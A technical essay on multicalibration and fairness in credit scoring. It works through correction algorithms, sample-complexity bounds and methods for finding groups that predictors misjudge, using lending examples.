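The mayor of A complains that the forecasts hurt tourism. A's two sunny days were as sunny as those in B, but had much worse forecasts. If a tour operator cancels trips whenever the forecast chance of rain is above 50%, it cancels on all of A's sunny days and none of B's.

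The mayor is right about the difference, but nobody could have known a year earlier which two days in A would be sunny. To give sunny days the same average forecast in both cities, the forecaster would have to understate the chance of rain in A or overstate it in B. Other researchers had already proved that, except in special cases, a predictor that is calibrated for two groups cannot also give people with the same outcome the same average score in both groups.

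The same thing happens when the lender corrects its scores. Suppose it now gives night-shift workers a score of 0.08 and the other 900 applicants about 0.21, and so accepts all the night-shift workers and refuses everyone else. Among people who would have repaid, it refuses none of the 92 night-shift workers and all 708 of the others. Before the correction it refused everyone, so the two groups had equal error rates, and making the scores more accurate created the largest possible gap between those rates.

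This does not make the correction unfair, since 92 creditworthy people now get loans and nobody loses one. But it shows that multicalibration is not enough for someone who thinks fairness requires equal error rates.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues accept that equal error rates are sometimes a proper goal, for instance when a group has lower incomes because of past discrimination. They consider accuracy more appropriate when predicting the risk of Tay-Sachs, a genetic disease that is more common among Ashkenazi Jews. A genomics company should not lower its risk estimates for Ashkenazi customers to match other people's, but it should not base them on ancestry alone either. Multicalibration would require it to look for differences in risk within both populations. They suggest that a lender could first make its predictor multicalibrated and then adjust its decisions to correct for past discrimination.

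## How a multicalibrated predictor is learned and what it costs

A lender can make an existing predictor multicalibrated by finding groups whose scores are wrong and correcting them until no such groups remain. Each correction is simple arithmetic, but finding the groups can take a lot of computing time. The lender also needs enough past loans to tell a real error from chance.

### The correction algorithm

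The algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues starts by giving everyone a score of 0.5, although any other predictor would do. It divides the scale from 0 to 1 into intervals of equal width λ. We will call the members of a group whose scores fall in the same interval a *slice*, such as night-shift workers with scores from 0.20 to 0.25. The algorithm then takes these steps:

1. Go through every group in the class C and every interval, skipping slices that contain less than a share αλ of their group.
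2. Use past outcomes to estimate how often the outcome occurs in the slice, and compare this rate with the slice's average score.
3. If they differ by more than the tolerance α, shift every score in the slice by the difference, and cut off any result below 0 or above 1.
4. Repeat until no slice needs correcting.
5. Give everyone in the same interval that interval's average score.

Because the estimates are imprecise, the algorithm may also correct some differences between α/2 and α.

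In the night-shift example, the algorithm lowers the scores of the 100 night-shift workers by 0.12, from 0.20 to their true rate of 0.08. The error for the other 900 applicants is within a tolerance of 0.05, so the algorithm does not change their scores.

### Why the corrections must stop

One pass through the groups is not always enough, because correcting one group's scores can introduce errors into another group's scores. Suppose 300 applicants fall into three equal sets: people who rent but don't have a new job, people who have a new job but don't rent, and people to whom both apply. Everyone starts with a score of 0.30, and everyone within a set has the same true probability of default.

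| | Rent only | Both | New job only | Mean squared error |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| True probability | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | |
| Scores at the start | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.0267 |
| After correcting renters | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.0200 |
| After correcting people with a new job | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.0033 |
| After correcting renters again | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0 |

The first correction makes the scores right for renters on average, but wrong for the people in the middle column, whose score was right before. The second correction restores their score, and the algorithm then has to correct the renters' scores again. With millions of overlapping groups, these corrections might seem endless.

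The last column shows why it cannot. The *mean squared error* is the average of (score − true probability)² over everyone. Take a slice in which everyone has the score v and the average true probability is m. The average squared error in the slice is

(v − m)² + the variance of the true probabilities around m.

Correcting the score to m removes the first term and leaves the second unchanged. If the slice contains a share w of the population, the population's overall mean squared error falls by w(v − m)².

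For the night-shift workers, the reduction is 0.1 × 0.12², or 0.00144. The lender can check this without knowing anyone's true probability, by comparing scores with outcomes (1 for a default, 0 for a repayment). With 8 defaults and 92 repayments, the squared differences add up to 8.80 at a score of 0.20 and 7.36 at a score of 0.08. Lowering the score reduces the total by 1.44, or 0.00144 per applicant across all 1,000 applicants.

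The mean squared error cannot fall below zero, and each correction reduces it by at least a fixed amount, so the corrections must stop. If α, λ and the minimum group size γ are all 0.05, the smallest slice that the algorithm checks contains one person in 8,000. Correcting an error of 0.05 in that slice reduces the mean squared error by about 0.0000003. If every prediction starts at 0.5, the initial mean squared error is at most 0.25, so there can be at most 800,000 corrections. The night-shift correction alone reduces the error by as much as 4,608 of the smallest corrections.

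Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that, allowing for imprecise estimates, the number of corrections when λ equals α is at most a constant times 1/α⁴γ, written O(1/α⁴γ).

### The size of the predictor

Each correction adds a small rule to the predictor, such as "if this person works nights and has a score between 0.20 and 0.25, subtract 0.12". To score a new applicant, the lender applies all these rules in order. If a circuit of size s can check whether someone belongs to a group, the whole predictor needs a circuit of size at most O(s/α⁴γ).

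This bound does not depend on the number of groups. A predictor multicalibrated on billions of groups need not be larger than one multicalibrated on thousands, as long as membership is equally easy to check.

### What happens to accuracy

Each correction brings the scores closer to the true probabilities on average, whereas many fairness requirements make predictions less accurate. A lender that starts with its best existing predictor loses no accuracy through the corrections if it has enough data to estimate the rates well. The final averaging step can reduce accuracy slightly.

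Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also prove that some α-multicalibrated predictor has a mean squared error less than 6α above that of the best predictor in a given set. To find it, they have the algorithm also check the slices that the predictors in that set define. Where the resulting predictor differs greatly from one in the set, it is more accurate.

The 6α bound is useful only when the tolerance α is small. At α = 0.05 the bound is 0.30, but giving everyone a score of 0.5 never produces a mean squared error above 0.25. At α = 0.001 the bound is 0.006, which could be small enough to be useful.

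When data is limited, multicalibration can reduce accuracy. Ye and Li (2026), in *Multicalibration Boosting*, study a general version of the correction algorithm. *Boosting* means building a predictor by adding up many small corrections. In their version, an *auditor*, such as a regression or a decision tree, uses one part of the data to learn where the current predictor is wrong. The algorithm uses a separate part to choose the worst error and decide when to stop. They find a trade-off between calibration and accuracy, because late corrections can fit noise in the data. Stopping early limits this problem.

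The stopping proof establishes only that the corrections end. Ye and Li show that, with enough data and rounds, the predictor approaches the best one that the permitted corrections can add up to. If the auditor can propose corrections based only on rent and working hours, the predictor will approach the best one those corrections can produce. The choice of auditor therefore largely determines which groups the lender protects.

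Ye and Li also prove how quickly the excess error shrinks. It shrinks gradually under a fairly weak condition on how the algorithm measures error, and by at least a fixed proportion in every round under a stronger one. They also show that the predictor is multicalibrated if the algorithm follows a common rule and stops once the largest error it finds in the separate data, suitably scaled, is below the tolerance.

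### Why the search is hard

With 20 intervals, one pass through the 472,760 conjunctions of up to four of the lender's 30 features covers about 9.5 million slices, which a computer can manage easily. If the lender allows up to ten features, there are about 40 billion groups, and each pass takes about 84,000 times as long.

The running time in the general theorem of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues is O(|C| · t · poly(1/α, 1/γ)), where |C| is the number of groups, t is the time needed to check whether someone belongs to one, and poly(…) is a polynomial. The time therefore grows in proportion to the number of groups, while the number of past loans the lender needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. That logarithm rises from about 13 to 24 when the number of groups rises from 472,760 to 40 billion. When there are very many groups, computing time becomes a problem long before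 the amount of data does.

The lender could avoid checking every group if it had a quick way to find one with an error. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that finding such a group is equivalent to a known problem in machine learning theory.

### Weak agnostic learning

Suppose each person has a label between −1 and 1. We can treat each group as a rule that assigns +1 to its members and −1 to everyone else. The rule's correlation with the labels is the average, over all people, of the value the rule assigns times the label.

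A *weak agnostic learner* for the class C has two thresholds, ρ and τ, with τ ≤ ρ. Whenever some rule in C has a correlation above ρ with the labels, the learner returns a function, not necessarily in C, whose correlation with the labels is above τ. The learner is "agnostic" because no rule in C has to fit the labels well, and "weak" because the function it returns only has to do slightly better than chance.

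To use such a learner, the lender gives each of the 1,000 applicants with a score of 0.20 the label

(score − outcome) / 2.

People who repaid get a label of 0.10, and people who defaulted get −0.40. The average label is 0.06 among night-shift workers and about −0.0067 among the others. The night-shift rule therefore has a correlation of 0.1 × 0.06 + 0.9 × 0.0067, or about 0.012.

A learner with ρ = 0.01 must then return a function that correlates with the labels. The lender lowers scores where the function is positive and raises them where it is negative. This step reduces the mean squared error even if the function matches no group in C, so the number of steps is again limited. The lender repeats the search with the labels' signs reversed to find groups whose risk it underestimates.

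The night-shift error is fairly large, but the general theorem requires a much more sensitive learner. When α, λ and γ are all 0.05, ρ can be at most about three in a million.

Conversely, a fast algorithm for learning multicalibrated predictors can be turned into a weak agnostic learner. The learner trains a multicalibrated predictor of the labels and returns the sign of each prediction. If the labels in some group are clearly positive on average, calibrated predictions for its members must also be positive on average, so the signs will correlate with the labels. For groups below the minimum size, or when the labels lean one way overall, a function that returns the same value, +1 or −1, for everyone is enough.

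Learning a multicalibrated predictor is therefore about as hard as agnostic learning, which computer scientists consider very hard in general. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, every general algorithm for learning multicalibrated predictors needs at least on the order of |C|ᶜ steps, for some constant c > 0. A much faster general method could detect patterns in functions that cryptographers design to look random.

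This result concerns the worst case. Faster learning may be possible if the groups have a convenient structure or the true probabilities follow an easily learned pattern. In practice, a lender would probably use a decision tree or a regression as its auditor. That may work well, but an auditor that finds no error may have missed one.

### Using the same loans twice

The algorithm corrects slices that look wrong in the lender's data, but some of them look wrong only by chance. If it checks 9.5 million slices, it will probably find several one-in-a-million coincidences. A correction based on a coincidence makes the scores worse for future applicants.

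If the lender fixes the list of checks in advance, it can allow for this with somewhat more data. About log|C|/(α²γ) loans are enough for multiaccuracy, the weaker guarantee that concerns only each group's average score. With α and γ at 0.05, that is 8,000 times the logarithm of the number of groups.

Multicalibration is harder because the slices depend on the current scores. Those scores depend on earlier corrections, which the algorithm based on the same data, so the lender cannot list all the checks in advance. It could collect new loans for each correction, but a simple analysis gives a bound on the number of loans needed that is proportional to 1/(α⁶γ⁶), which is about four quadrillion in this example.

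Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead use *differential privacy*. An analysis is differentially private if changing one person's record hardly changes the probability of any result. Researchers developed differential privacy to protect people in a dataset, but it also limits how much an analysis can depend on chance features of the sample, so the conclusions are likely to hold for new people too.

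In this version, the algorithm accesses the data only through a separate program. For each slice, the algorithm submits its current average score, and the program checks it against the data after adding random noise. If the score is close enough, the program reports only that. Otherwise, it returns a noisy estimate of the true rate. The number of corrections is limited, so the program returns few such estimates.

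With this method, the number of loans needed is

O(log|C| / (α^(11/2) γ^(3/2))).

With α and γ at 0.05, this is 1.28 billion times the logarithm of the number of groups, ignoring constant factors. That is about three million times less than the simple approach needs, but 400 times more than the lender would need if it could list all the slices in advance.

### How many records are enough

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* shows that learning a multicalibrated predictor takes about 1/ε³ records, ignoring logarithmic factors, where ε is the summed error weighted by population share. No algorithm can do substantially better in general. These results apply when the number of groups may grow as ε shrinks, but no faster than a power of 1/ε. The 2018 algorithm, converted to the same measure, needs about log|C|/ε⁷ records.

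| Records needed, without constants or logarithms | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.005 |
|--|--|--|--|
| Ordinary calibration, 1/ε² | 400 | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Multicalibration, 2026 bound, 1/ε³ | 8,000 | 1 million | 8 million |
| Multicalibration, 2018 bound, 1/ε⁷ | 1.28 billion | 100 trillion | 12,800 trillion |

Ordinary calibration takes little data because a lender can achieve it by giving everyone the average default rate, which it can estimate from a few hundred loans. With three fixed groups, the lender only needs to estimate a rate for each of the eight possible combinations of membership, so the number of records it needs still grows with 1/ε².

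The proof that about 1/ε³ records are necessary uses a population with about 1/ε kinds of people, whose true probabilities rise in small steps. The groups are chosen so that a multicalibrated predictor has to get nearly all of these probabilities right to within about ε. Estimating one probability that precisely takes about 1/ε² records, so estimating about 1/ε of them takes about 1/ε³ records.

The algorithm that achieves this bound also avoids the problem of reused data, and it does so without differential privacy. It goes through past loans one at a time and predicts each outcome before using it, so every loan is a new test of the current predictor. At the end, it combines all the predictors it has produced.

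The task may be harder for small groups than the table suggests. Keeping the error for night-shift workers below 0.05 requires ε = 0.005, which takes about 8 million records rather than 8,000.

The new result is a large improvement on the 2018 bound for summed error, but it does not improve the bound for the original definition if the lender meets that definition by making the summed error small. Suppose the lender wants to meet it with α and γ at 0.05. A summed error of 0.05³, or 0.000125, would guarantee this, but 1/ε³ would then be 512 billion, while the 2018 bound for the 472,760 conjunctions is about 17 billion.

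### Removing chance from the scores

The combined predictor in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* draws each applicant's score at random from several possible ones. Two people with identical records can therefore get different scores, and one might get a loan while the other is refused.

The lender might make all the random draws in advance and keep the results. This works if every record is rare, but it can fail when many people have the same record. Suppose half the applicants never default, the other half always do, and everyone within each half has the same record. A predictor gives each safe applicant a score of 1/3 with probability 2/3, and a score of 2/3 otherwise. It gives each risky applicant a score of 2/3 with probability 2/3, and a score of 1/3 otherwise. This predictor is perfectly calibrated, because a third of the people who get 1/3 default, as do two thirds of those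 who get 2/3. But if the lender fixes one of these scores for everyone in each half, the calibration error is at least 1/6.

Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, solve this problem. Their algorithm first estimates a range for the true probability of each record, which is narrow if the record is common. It then allows only scores in or near that range, so fixing the draws has little effect on common records. The resulting predictor always gives the same score to the same record, and it needs about

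1/ε³ + log|C|/ε²

training records. For the 472,760 conjunctions and ε = 0.05, that is about 13,000, again without constants and other logarithmic factors. Earlier methods with fixed scores needed about 1/ε⁶ or more.

A lender with too few records for multicalibration could choose a weaker guarantee. *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* (Lu, Noarov and Roth, 2026) studies one that combines multiaccuracy in every group with ordinary calibration overall. This guarantee needs fewer records than multicalibration, and fewer still if the scores may be randomized. These savings disappear once the logarithm of the number of groups reaches about 1/ε, which is roughly 500 million groups for ε = 0.05.

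Predicting more than an average takes more work. A lender may want to know how much the loss on a loan could vary, as well as its expected size. Suppose some borrowers always cost it €1,000 and others always €2,000. The loss doesn't vary within either group, but it does vary across the two combined, so no single estimate of variance can be right for each group and for the whole population. The lender can solve this by also predicting the average loss, which separates the two kinds of borrower.

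*Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) shows that predicting k linked quantities takes about 1/ε^(k+2) records. At ε = 0.05, predicting the mean, variance and skewness together would take about 3.2 million records, compared with 8,000 for the mean alone.

### Predicting as outcomes arrive

The bounds so far assume that past and future applicants come from the same population. In *online* multicalibration, a forecaster learns the outcome of each prediction before making the next. The guarantee must hold for any sequence of people and outcomes, even one an opponent designed to cause errors.

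*Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) proves that, apart from logarithmic factors, the total error over T predictions must grow at least as fast as T^(2/3), the rate the best known algorithms achieve. At that rate, the total error after a million predictions is about 10,000, or 0.01 per prediction.

The figure comes from balancing two errors. If a forecaster makes T predictions and knows each true probability but rounds it to one of m values, rounding adds a total error of up to about T/m. Having more values reduces this error, but she uses each one less often, so chance differences between predictions and outcomes average out less. These differences add up to about √(mT). With a million predictions and 100 values, both errors are about 10,000.

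In ordinary calibration, a forecaster can do slightly better than this by shading some predictions so that errors cancel. In multicalibration, three groups are enough to prevent this if group membership may depend on the prediction. The first contains predictions that are clearly too high, the second those clearly too low, and the third those close to the true probability. If the forecaster shades many predictions, an error appears in one of the first two groups; otherwise, the chance differences remain in the third.

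The result also holds for groups that depend only on a person's features, as in the lending example, but only if the number of groups grows with T. With a few fixed groups, the forecaster can run a separate calibration algorithm for each combination of group memberships and do as well as in ordinary calibration.

### Searching without a list, and checking someone else's predictor

The algorithms with the best sample bounds go through the groups one by one, which is impossible when the class of groups is very large. *Empirical risk minimisation* (ERM) is choosing, from a class of rules, the one that best fits a set of records. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* studies how much data a learner needs if it can search the groups only through a program that performs ERM.

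Learning the predictor takes about d/ε³ records, where d is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of people that the rules in the class can divide in every possible way. This is a large improvement on the 2018 algorithm, since earlier methods of this kind needed at least about 1/ε⁷. A learner that can list the groups needs only about 1/ε³ + d/ε². With ε = 0.05 and d = 400, that is 168,000 records instead of 3.2 million. For classes with a large VC dimension, a learner that makes only a reasonable number of searches cannot avoid needing the extra records.

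The method is fast only if the ERM program is fast. A program that always finds the best-fitting rule can also serve as a weak agnostic learner, so the 2018 hardness result still applies.

A regulator who wants to measure the error of a company's finished predictor can face a harder task than the company that trained it. The scores may be too high for a group at some values and too low at others, so the direct way to find the group with the largest summed error is to run a separate search for each possible pattern of high and low. With 20 possible scores, that takes about a million searches. The paper proves, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that for some classes no fast algorithm can closely approximate the error, although ERM is fast for those classes.

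The regulator could instead measure a stricter quantity, the *swap* error, which lets the worst group differ at each score. With 20 scores, this takes only 40 searches. If the swap error is low, the ordinary error is low too, but the swap error can be high even when no single group has a large error.

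## Which groups the guarantee leaves out, and other ways to find them

A predictor with no multicalibration error can still be wrong about many people, because the guarantee covers only the groups in C. The lender determines those groups by choosing what to record, what kinds of rules to check and how large a group must be. Researchers have developed methods that do not start from a list of rules, but these depend on their own assumptions.

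### Groups that no rule picks out

Suppose the lender checks only rules that use one feature at a time. It gives 1,000 applicants a score of 0.20. There are 250 people in each of the four combinations below, and their actual default rates are:

| | Rents | Owns | All |
|--|--|--|--|
| Works nights | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Works days | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| All | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The score is right for all four groups the lender checks, but it is ten percentage points off for every combination. With a cut-off of 15%, the lender refuses 500 people whose risk is only 10%.

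Rules with two features would reveal the error. But a class of four-feature conjunctions could miss the same kind of pattern in five features, where risk depends on whether a person has an odd or even number of them. Real data probably seldom contain such an exact pattern, though weaker versions could still hide an error.

The guarantee also covers some groups outside C. If it holds for two groups that do not overlap, it holds for the two combined, because at each score the combined error is an average of their errors. So with two-feature rules, the lender would also protect the group made up of renters who work nights and homeowners who work days, although no single rule describes that group.

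### Groups whose distinguishing feature is missing

Suppose 200 loan applicants have identical records, and the predictor gives each a 0.20 probability of default. Half have relatives who would help with a missed payment, but the lender does not ask about relatives. Of the applicants with helpful relatives, 5% would default, compared with 35% of the rest. The true probability p* depends only on the information available to the predictor, so it is 0.20 for all 200 people. The predictor is therefore correct by that standard, even though its score for the applicants with helpful relatives is four times their actual default rate.

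Sometimes people have already named a group, but the lender's data do not show who belongs to it. Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues (2025), in *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, study this case. They assume that someone with separate data on membership has built a proxy, which guesses from the other features who is in the group. If the proxy misclassifies a share e of the population, the error for the real group is at most the error for the proxy group plus

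min(e, √(e × mean squared error)),

where the mean squared error compares the predictor's scores with actual outcomes. Both group errors are weighted by the group's share of the population, which makes the bound weak for small groups. Suppose night-shift workers are 10% of applicants, the proxy misclassifies 4% of applicants, and the mean squared error is 0.16. The extra term is then 0.04. Even if the predictor is perfect for the proxy group, its average error for the real night-shift workers could be as high as 0.04 / 0.10, or 0.40. To guarantee an error below 0.05, the proxy would have to misclassify fewer than 0.5% of applicants.

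Bharti and colleagues also show that correcting a predictor for the proxy groups can substantially reduce the worst possible error for the real groups. But someone has to think of a group before building a proxy for it, so the method cannot be used to find an ad hoc group.

### Groups that are too small, or visible only afterwards

With a minimum size γ of 0.05, a group of 40 among 1,000 applicants has no protection. At a bank with two million customers, the same minimum would exclude groups of up to 100,000 people. A lender with enough data can lower the minimum, but going from 0.05 to 0.005 multiplies the number of loans in the 2018 bound by about 32.

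Other groups can be identified only after the lender has made its predictions. Borrowers whose employers unexpectedly go bankrupt the next year will default more often than predicted, but nothing in their applications sets them apart. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues deliberately exclude such groups, along with the group of people who happened to repay.

A group that someone notices late does not always belong in this category. Suppose the lender finds that, among loans made in March, people with old phones repaid more often than predicted. It can write a rule that picks out people with old phones and test the rule on loans made in April. If the error persists, a rule could have picked out the group from the start. If the error disappears, the March result was probably chance.

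### Whether choosing C names the groups in advance

The guarantee can protect night-shift workers without anyone having thought of them, but only if someone has decided to record working hours. Someone also has to decide how much detail to record. If the lender stores age only in ten-year bands, for example, no rule can separate 21-year-olds from 29-year-olds.

Some classes limit the possible groups in advance more than others. Kearns and colleagues define groups using only protected attributes, and they tested their method with 18 of them. The number of possible groups was enormous, but it could not have included slow scrollers, just as a closed legal list could not. A class of circuits that can use every recorded feature limits the possible groups much less.

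Even then, the organisation limits how anyone can describe a group, because it chooses what to record based on what is useful to it. A lender may record that someone moved house but not why. A reasonable minimum would be to let the rules use every feature the predictor uses. Otherwise, a lender could treat people differently because of how they scroll and never check whether slow scrollers' scores are right.

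### Whether small groups get a lower standard

In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues object to fairness measures that give less weight to small groups. They criticise subgroup fairness in particular, because it multiplies the gap between a group and the population by the group's share of the population. In their examples, the gap is in accuracy, the share of people for whom a yes-or-no prediction is right.

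Suppose the product must stay below 0.01. A group with less than 1% of the population can never exceed this limit, since no gap is larger than 1. The model could be wrong about every member and right about everyone else, and it would still pass. Among larger groups, one that is a tenth the size of another may have a gap ten times as large. Himmelreich and colleagues think this violates what they call *minimal justice*, the requirement that a fairness standard not be lower for groups that are already disadvantaged. Such groups are often small, or at least poorly represented in the data.

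They also argue that the measure discourages companies from collecting data. In their example, a model is right for 15% of a group and 85% of the population, a gap of 0.7. If the group makes up 1% of the data, the gap multiplied by the group's share is 0.007. If the company collects more data on the group, so that it makes up 20%, the product rises to 0.14 (the paper prints 0.014). With a limit of 0.05, the model would pass before the extra data was collected and fail afterwards, although it treats nobody worse.

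These figures cannot all be right, because a model that is correct for only 15% of one fifth of the population can be correct for at most 83% of the whole population. But if its accuracy for everyone else stays the same, the product still rises to about 0.11, and the model still fails.

This second objection applies only if the company measures the group's share in its own dataset. Kearns and colleagues define that share as a share of the population, which does not change when a company collects more records about some people. In experiments by Himmelreich and colleagues, the product mostly rose when they added data on a small group alone, and stayed level or tended to fall when they added data on everyone.

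The first objection is harder to answer and partly applies to multicalibration. The original definition gives every group above the minimum size the same tolerance and gives smaller groups no guarantee. The table compares subgroup fairness with a limit of 0.01 to multicalibration with γ = 0.01 and α = 0.05.

| Group's share of the population | Largest gap under subgroup fairness | Largest error under multicalibration, for most members |
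|--|--|--|
| 20% | 5 points | 5 points |
| 2% | 50 points | 5 points |
| 0.5% | No limit | No limit |

The newer versions of multicalibration that weight errors by population share are open to the whole objection.

Most ad hoc groups have no history of disadvantage, so minimal justice does not directly protect them. But someone whose risk the lender overestimates has the same complaint whether her group has 50 people or 50,000. Kearns and colleagues defend the allowance for small groups by arguing that nobody can estimate rates reliably from too few people. That is a reason to require a minimum number of records, and a large bank could have enough records even for a group that makes up a tiny share of its customers.

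### Two tests for a small group

Himmelreich and colleagues propose two tests that depend on the number of people in a group instead of its share. An auditor first chooses a standard c, the accuracy that every group should get. For a group of n people with an observed accuracy of m, both tests use the range

m ± 1.64 × √(m(1 − m) / n).

The *optimist's test* assumes the model is fair and rejects it only if the top of some group's range is below c. The *pessimist's test* assumes the model is unfair and approves it only if the bottom of every group's range is above c.

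Suppose the standard is 70% and the model is right for 15 of 25 night-shift workers, or 60%. The margin is 1.64 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 25), or about 0.16, so the range runs from 44% to 76%. The model passes the optimist's test because its true accuracy could plausibly be 70%, but fails the pessimist's test because it could also plausibly be well below that. With 1,000 workers and the same accuracy, the range would be roughly 57% to 63%, and the model would fail both tests.

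Under the optimist's test, a lender can benefit from knowing little about a group, while the pessimist's test gives it a reason to find out more. This difference may be smaller in practice. Himmelreich and colleagues trained models on 18 datasets with increasing amounts of data about the group that determined the result. With more data, even the optimist's figure tended to improve, as did the models' accuracy.

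The formula works badly for very small groups. If a model is right about all three people in a group, the margin is zero, and the pessimist's test treats perfect accuracy as certain. In one dataset, the group that determined the pessimist's figure had a single member, and the figure was −0.11, even though accuracy can't be negative.

Himmelreich and colleagues also leave aside the problem of testing many overlapping groups. If the lender tested all 472,760 conjunctions of up to four features, and the model's accuracy exactly met the standard for each, the optimist's test would reject about 23,600 groups by chance. The pessimist's test would almost never approve a model, since one unlucky group is enough to block approval.

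A fixed standard of accuracy also works poorly for risk estimates. If everyone in a group has a 40% chance of default, no yes-or-no prediction can be right for more than 60% of them on average. Even a predictor that estimated each person's risk exactly would miss a standard of 70%. An auditor could avoid this problem by calculating a similar range for the group's calibration error.

Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, handle small numbers with more care. They compare a group's rate of favourable decisions with everyone else's, and switch to a Bayesian calculation when any of the relevant counts is below 30. They also calculate how many refusals a group needs before it can show that it is at a disadvantage:

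| Refusal rate in the population | Group size | Refusals needed |
|--|--|--|
| 30% | 10 | 6 |
| 40% | 10 | 8 |
| 50% | 10 | 9 |
| 90% | 35 | 35 |

When a lender refuses 90% of applicants, an auditor cannot show that a group of 20 is at a disadvantage, even if the lender refuses all 20. These figures are for testing a single group. An auditor who searched thousands of groups for the worst one would need stronger evidence.

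### Clusters in the data

In multicalibration, a person's record alone determines whether she belongs to a group. Dai, Haghtalab and Zhao (2024), in *Learning With Multi-Group Guarantees For Clusterable Subpopulations*, define groups by how the records of the whole population cluster. They assume that the population is a mixture of a fixed number of groups, and that each group's records follow a certain pattern, such as a bell curve around the group's average. Nobody sees which group a record came from, so a person belongs to each group only with some probability.

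Suppose an applicant is 70% likely to belong to cluster A and 30% likely to belong to cluster B, and her score is 0.10 too high. *Discriminant* error assigns the whole 0.10 to A, the more likely cluster. *Likelihood* error assigns 0.07 to A and 0.03 to B. Splitting the error this way gives small clusters better protection.

Dai and colleagues build a representative set of all the plausible ways to divide the population, then use a multicalibration algorithm to keep the predictions calibrated under all of these divisions at once. The total error over T predictions grows like √T, even if the clusters overlap. The more obvious approach is to find the clusters and then calibrate the scores within each one, but its total error grows like T^(2/3), and the clusters have to be far enough apart for an algorithm to distinguish them. After a million predictions, the two rates give 1,000 and 10,000,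 ignoring constants.

The T^(2/3) lower bound for online multicalibration does not rule this out, because Dai and colleagues count only the largest error at any one score, rather than the sum over all scores, and assume that everyone comes from the same unchanging population.

A lender could therefore protect clusters by making accurate predictions for them, without identifying them or learning whom it had been misjudging. It would have to assume how many clusters there are, what pattern their records follow, and that none is very small. The method also assumes that once a person's record is known, knowing her cluster doesn't help predict the outcome. This assumption fails if clusters differ in unrecorded advantages that affect the outcome, such as helpful relatives. Many ad hoc groups are also not clusters. For example, if slow scrollers resemble everyone else in all other respects, their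 records may not form a separate cluster.

*Fair Conformal Classification via Learning Representation-Based Groups* (2026) applies a related idea to programs that give a set of possible answers, meant to include the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. The method learns to find groups for which the sets miss the right answer too often. It defines these groups by abstract features it derives from the data, so they can be harder to interpret than groups based on recorded features.

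An auditor can also cluster people by how a model treats them. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to a simple scoring rule from the Dutch agency that pays student grants. From 2012 to 2023, the agency used the rule to decide which students to investigate for falsely claiming to live away from their parents. The rule was based only on students' type of education, their age and the distance to their parents' address.

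The audit tool repeatedly splits the cluster in which treatment varies most. It divided 214,599 students from 2014 into three clusters. In one, half the students had a high-risk score, compared with 3% and 19% in the others. Students in that cluster were more often in vocational education and lived closer to their parents. An estimated 41% had a non-European migration background, compared with 10% and 17% in the other clusters, so a group that looked ad hoc overlapped heavily with one that the law protects.

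The tool clustered students by the same three features that the scoring rule used, so it unsurprisingly found a cluster with many high scores. The link to migration background came from separate government statistics. The agency knew the true outcome for only 3,179 students, so the audit measured which students the rule flagged, not which ones it misjudged. Holstege and colleagues set the minimum cluster size at 5,000 or more, which would hide many smaller groups.

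### Training for the worst-off group

Another approach is to train a model to do as well as possible for whichever group it serves worst. Tatsunori Hashimoto and colleagues proposed an influential version in 2018. Their method needs no data on who belongs to which group, only an assumed minimum group size, as a share of the population. It limits the average error, or *loss*, for every group at least that large.

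If every group contains at least 10% of the population, no group can have a higher average loss than the 10% of people with the highest losses. Training the model to reduce the average loss of that 10% therefore also limits the average loss of every group.

The weakness is that the worst tenth can be a group that is identifiable only after the outcomes are known. Suppose 1,000 applicants have identical records and 100 of them will default, so the right score for everyone is 0.10. Under squared-error loss, each defaulter then has a loss of 0.81 and everyone else has a loss of 0.01. The defaulters are the worst tenth, and because their records match everyone else's, the model can reduce their loss only by raising everyone's score. The worst tenth's loss is lowest when everyone's score is 0.50, which is five times the true risk.

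Later work narrowed the range of groups. Bharti and colleagues describe a method from 2020 that trains a model against a very large set of subgroups, on the reasoning that any good proxy for a sensitive feature would be among them. If a program must be able to pick out those subgroups from the features, the method avoids the problem in the example, because nothing in the features distinguishes the future defaulters.

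*Robust Mixture Models for Algorithmic Fairness Under Latent Heterogeneity* (2025) presents a method that assumes the population contains a certain number of hidden subgroups, and learns them while improving predictions for those with the worst results. Developers still have to decide which attributes are relevant to fairness, because the method needs some of them to find the subgroups. The paper also warns that a model with low error for the worst-off group may still fail other standards of fairness. Holstege and colleagues make the same point about training for the worst-off group in general.

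### Scanning for the most misjudged group

A lender can search directly for groups for whom its predictor is inaccurate. Zhang and Neill (2016), in *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers*, developed a *bias scan* to do this. It searches over every subgroup defined by a set of allowed values for each feature, such as renters who are under 25 or over 60. Four features with five values each already give about 920,000 subgroups.

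For each subgroup, the scan measures how much better the predictions would fit if someone multiplied all its members' odds by the same number q. The score is the largest value, over all q, of

log(q) × (number of defaults) − the sum of log(1 − p + qp),

where p is each member's predicted probability. For the 100 night-shift workers with a score of 0.20 and 8 defaults, the best q is about 0.35 and the score is 5.5. The observed defaults are then about 250 times as likely under the corrected odds as under the original ones.

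To avoid calculating this for every subgroup, the scan holds all the features but one fixed and finds the best set of values for the remaining feature, which takes few steps because it can sort the values first. It then moves on to the next feature, and stops when the score no longer improves. This is fast, but it may miss the subgroup with the highest score. To check whether the result could be due to chance, Zhang and Neill simulate outcomes assuming the predictor is right and run the same scan on them.

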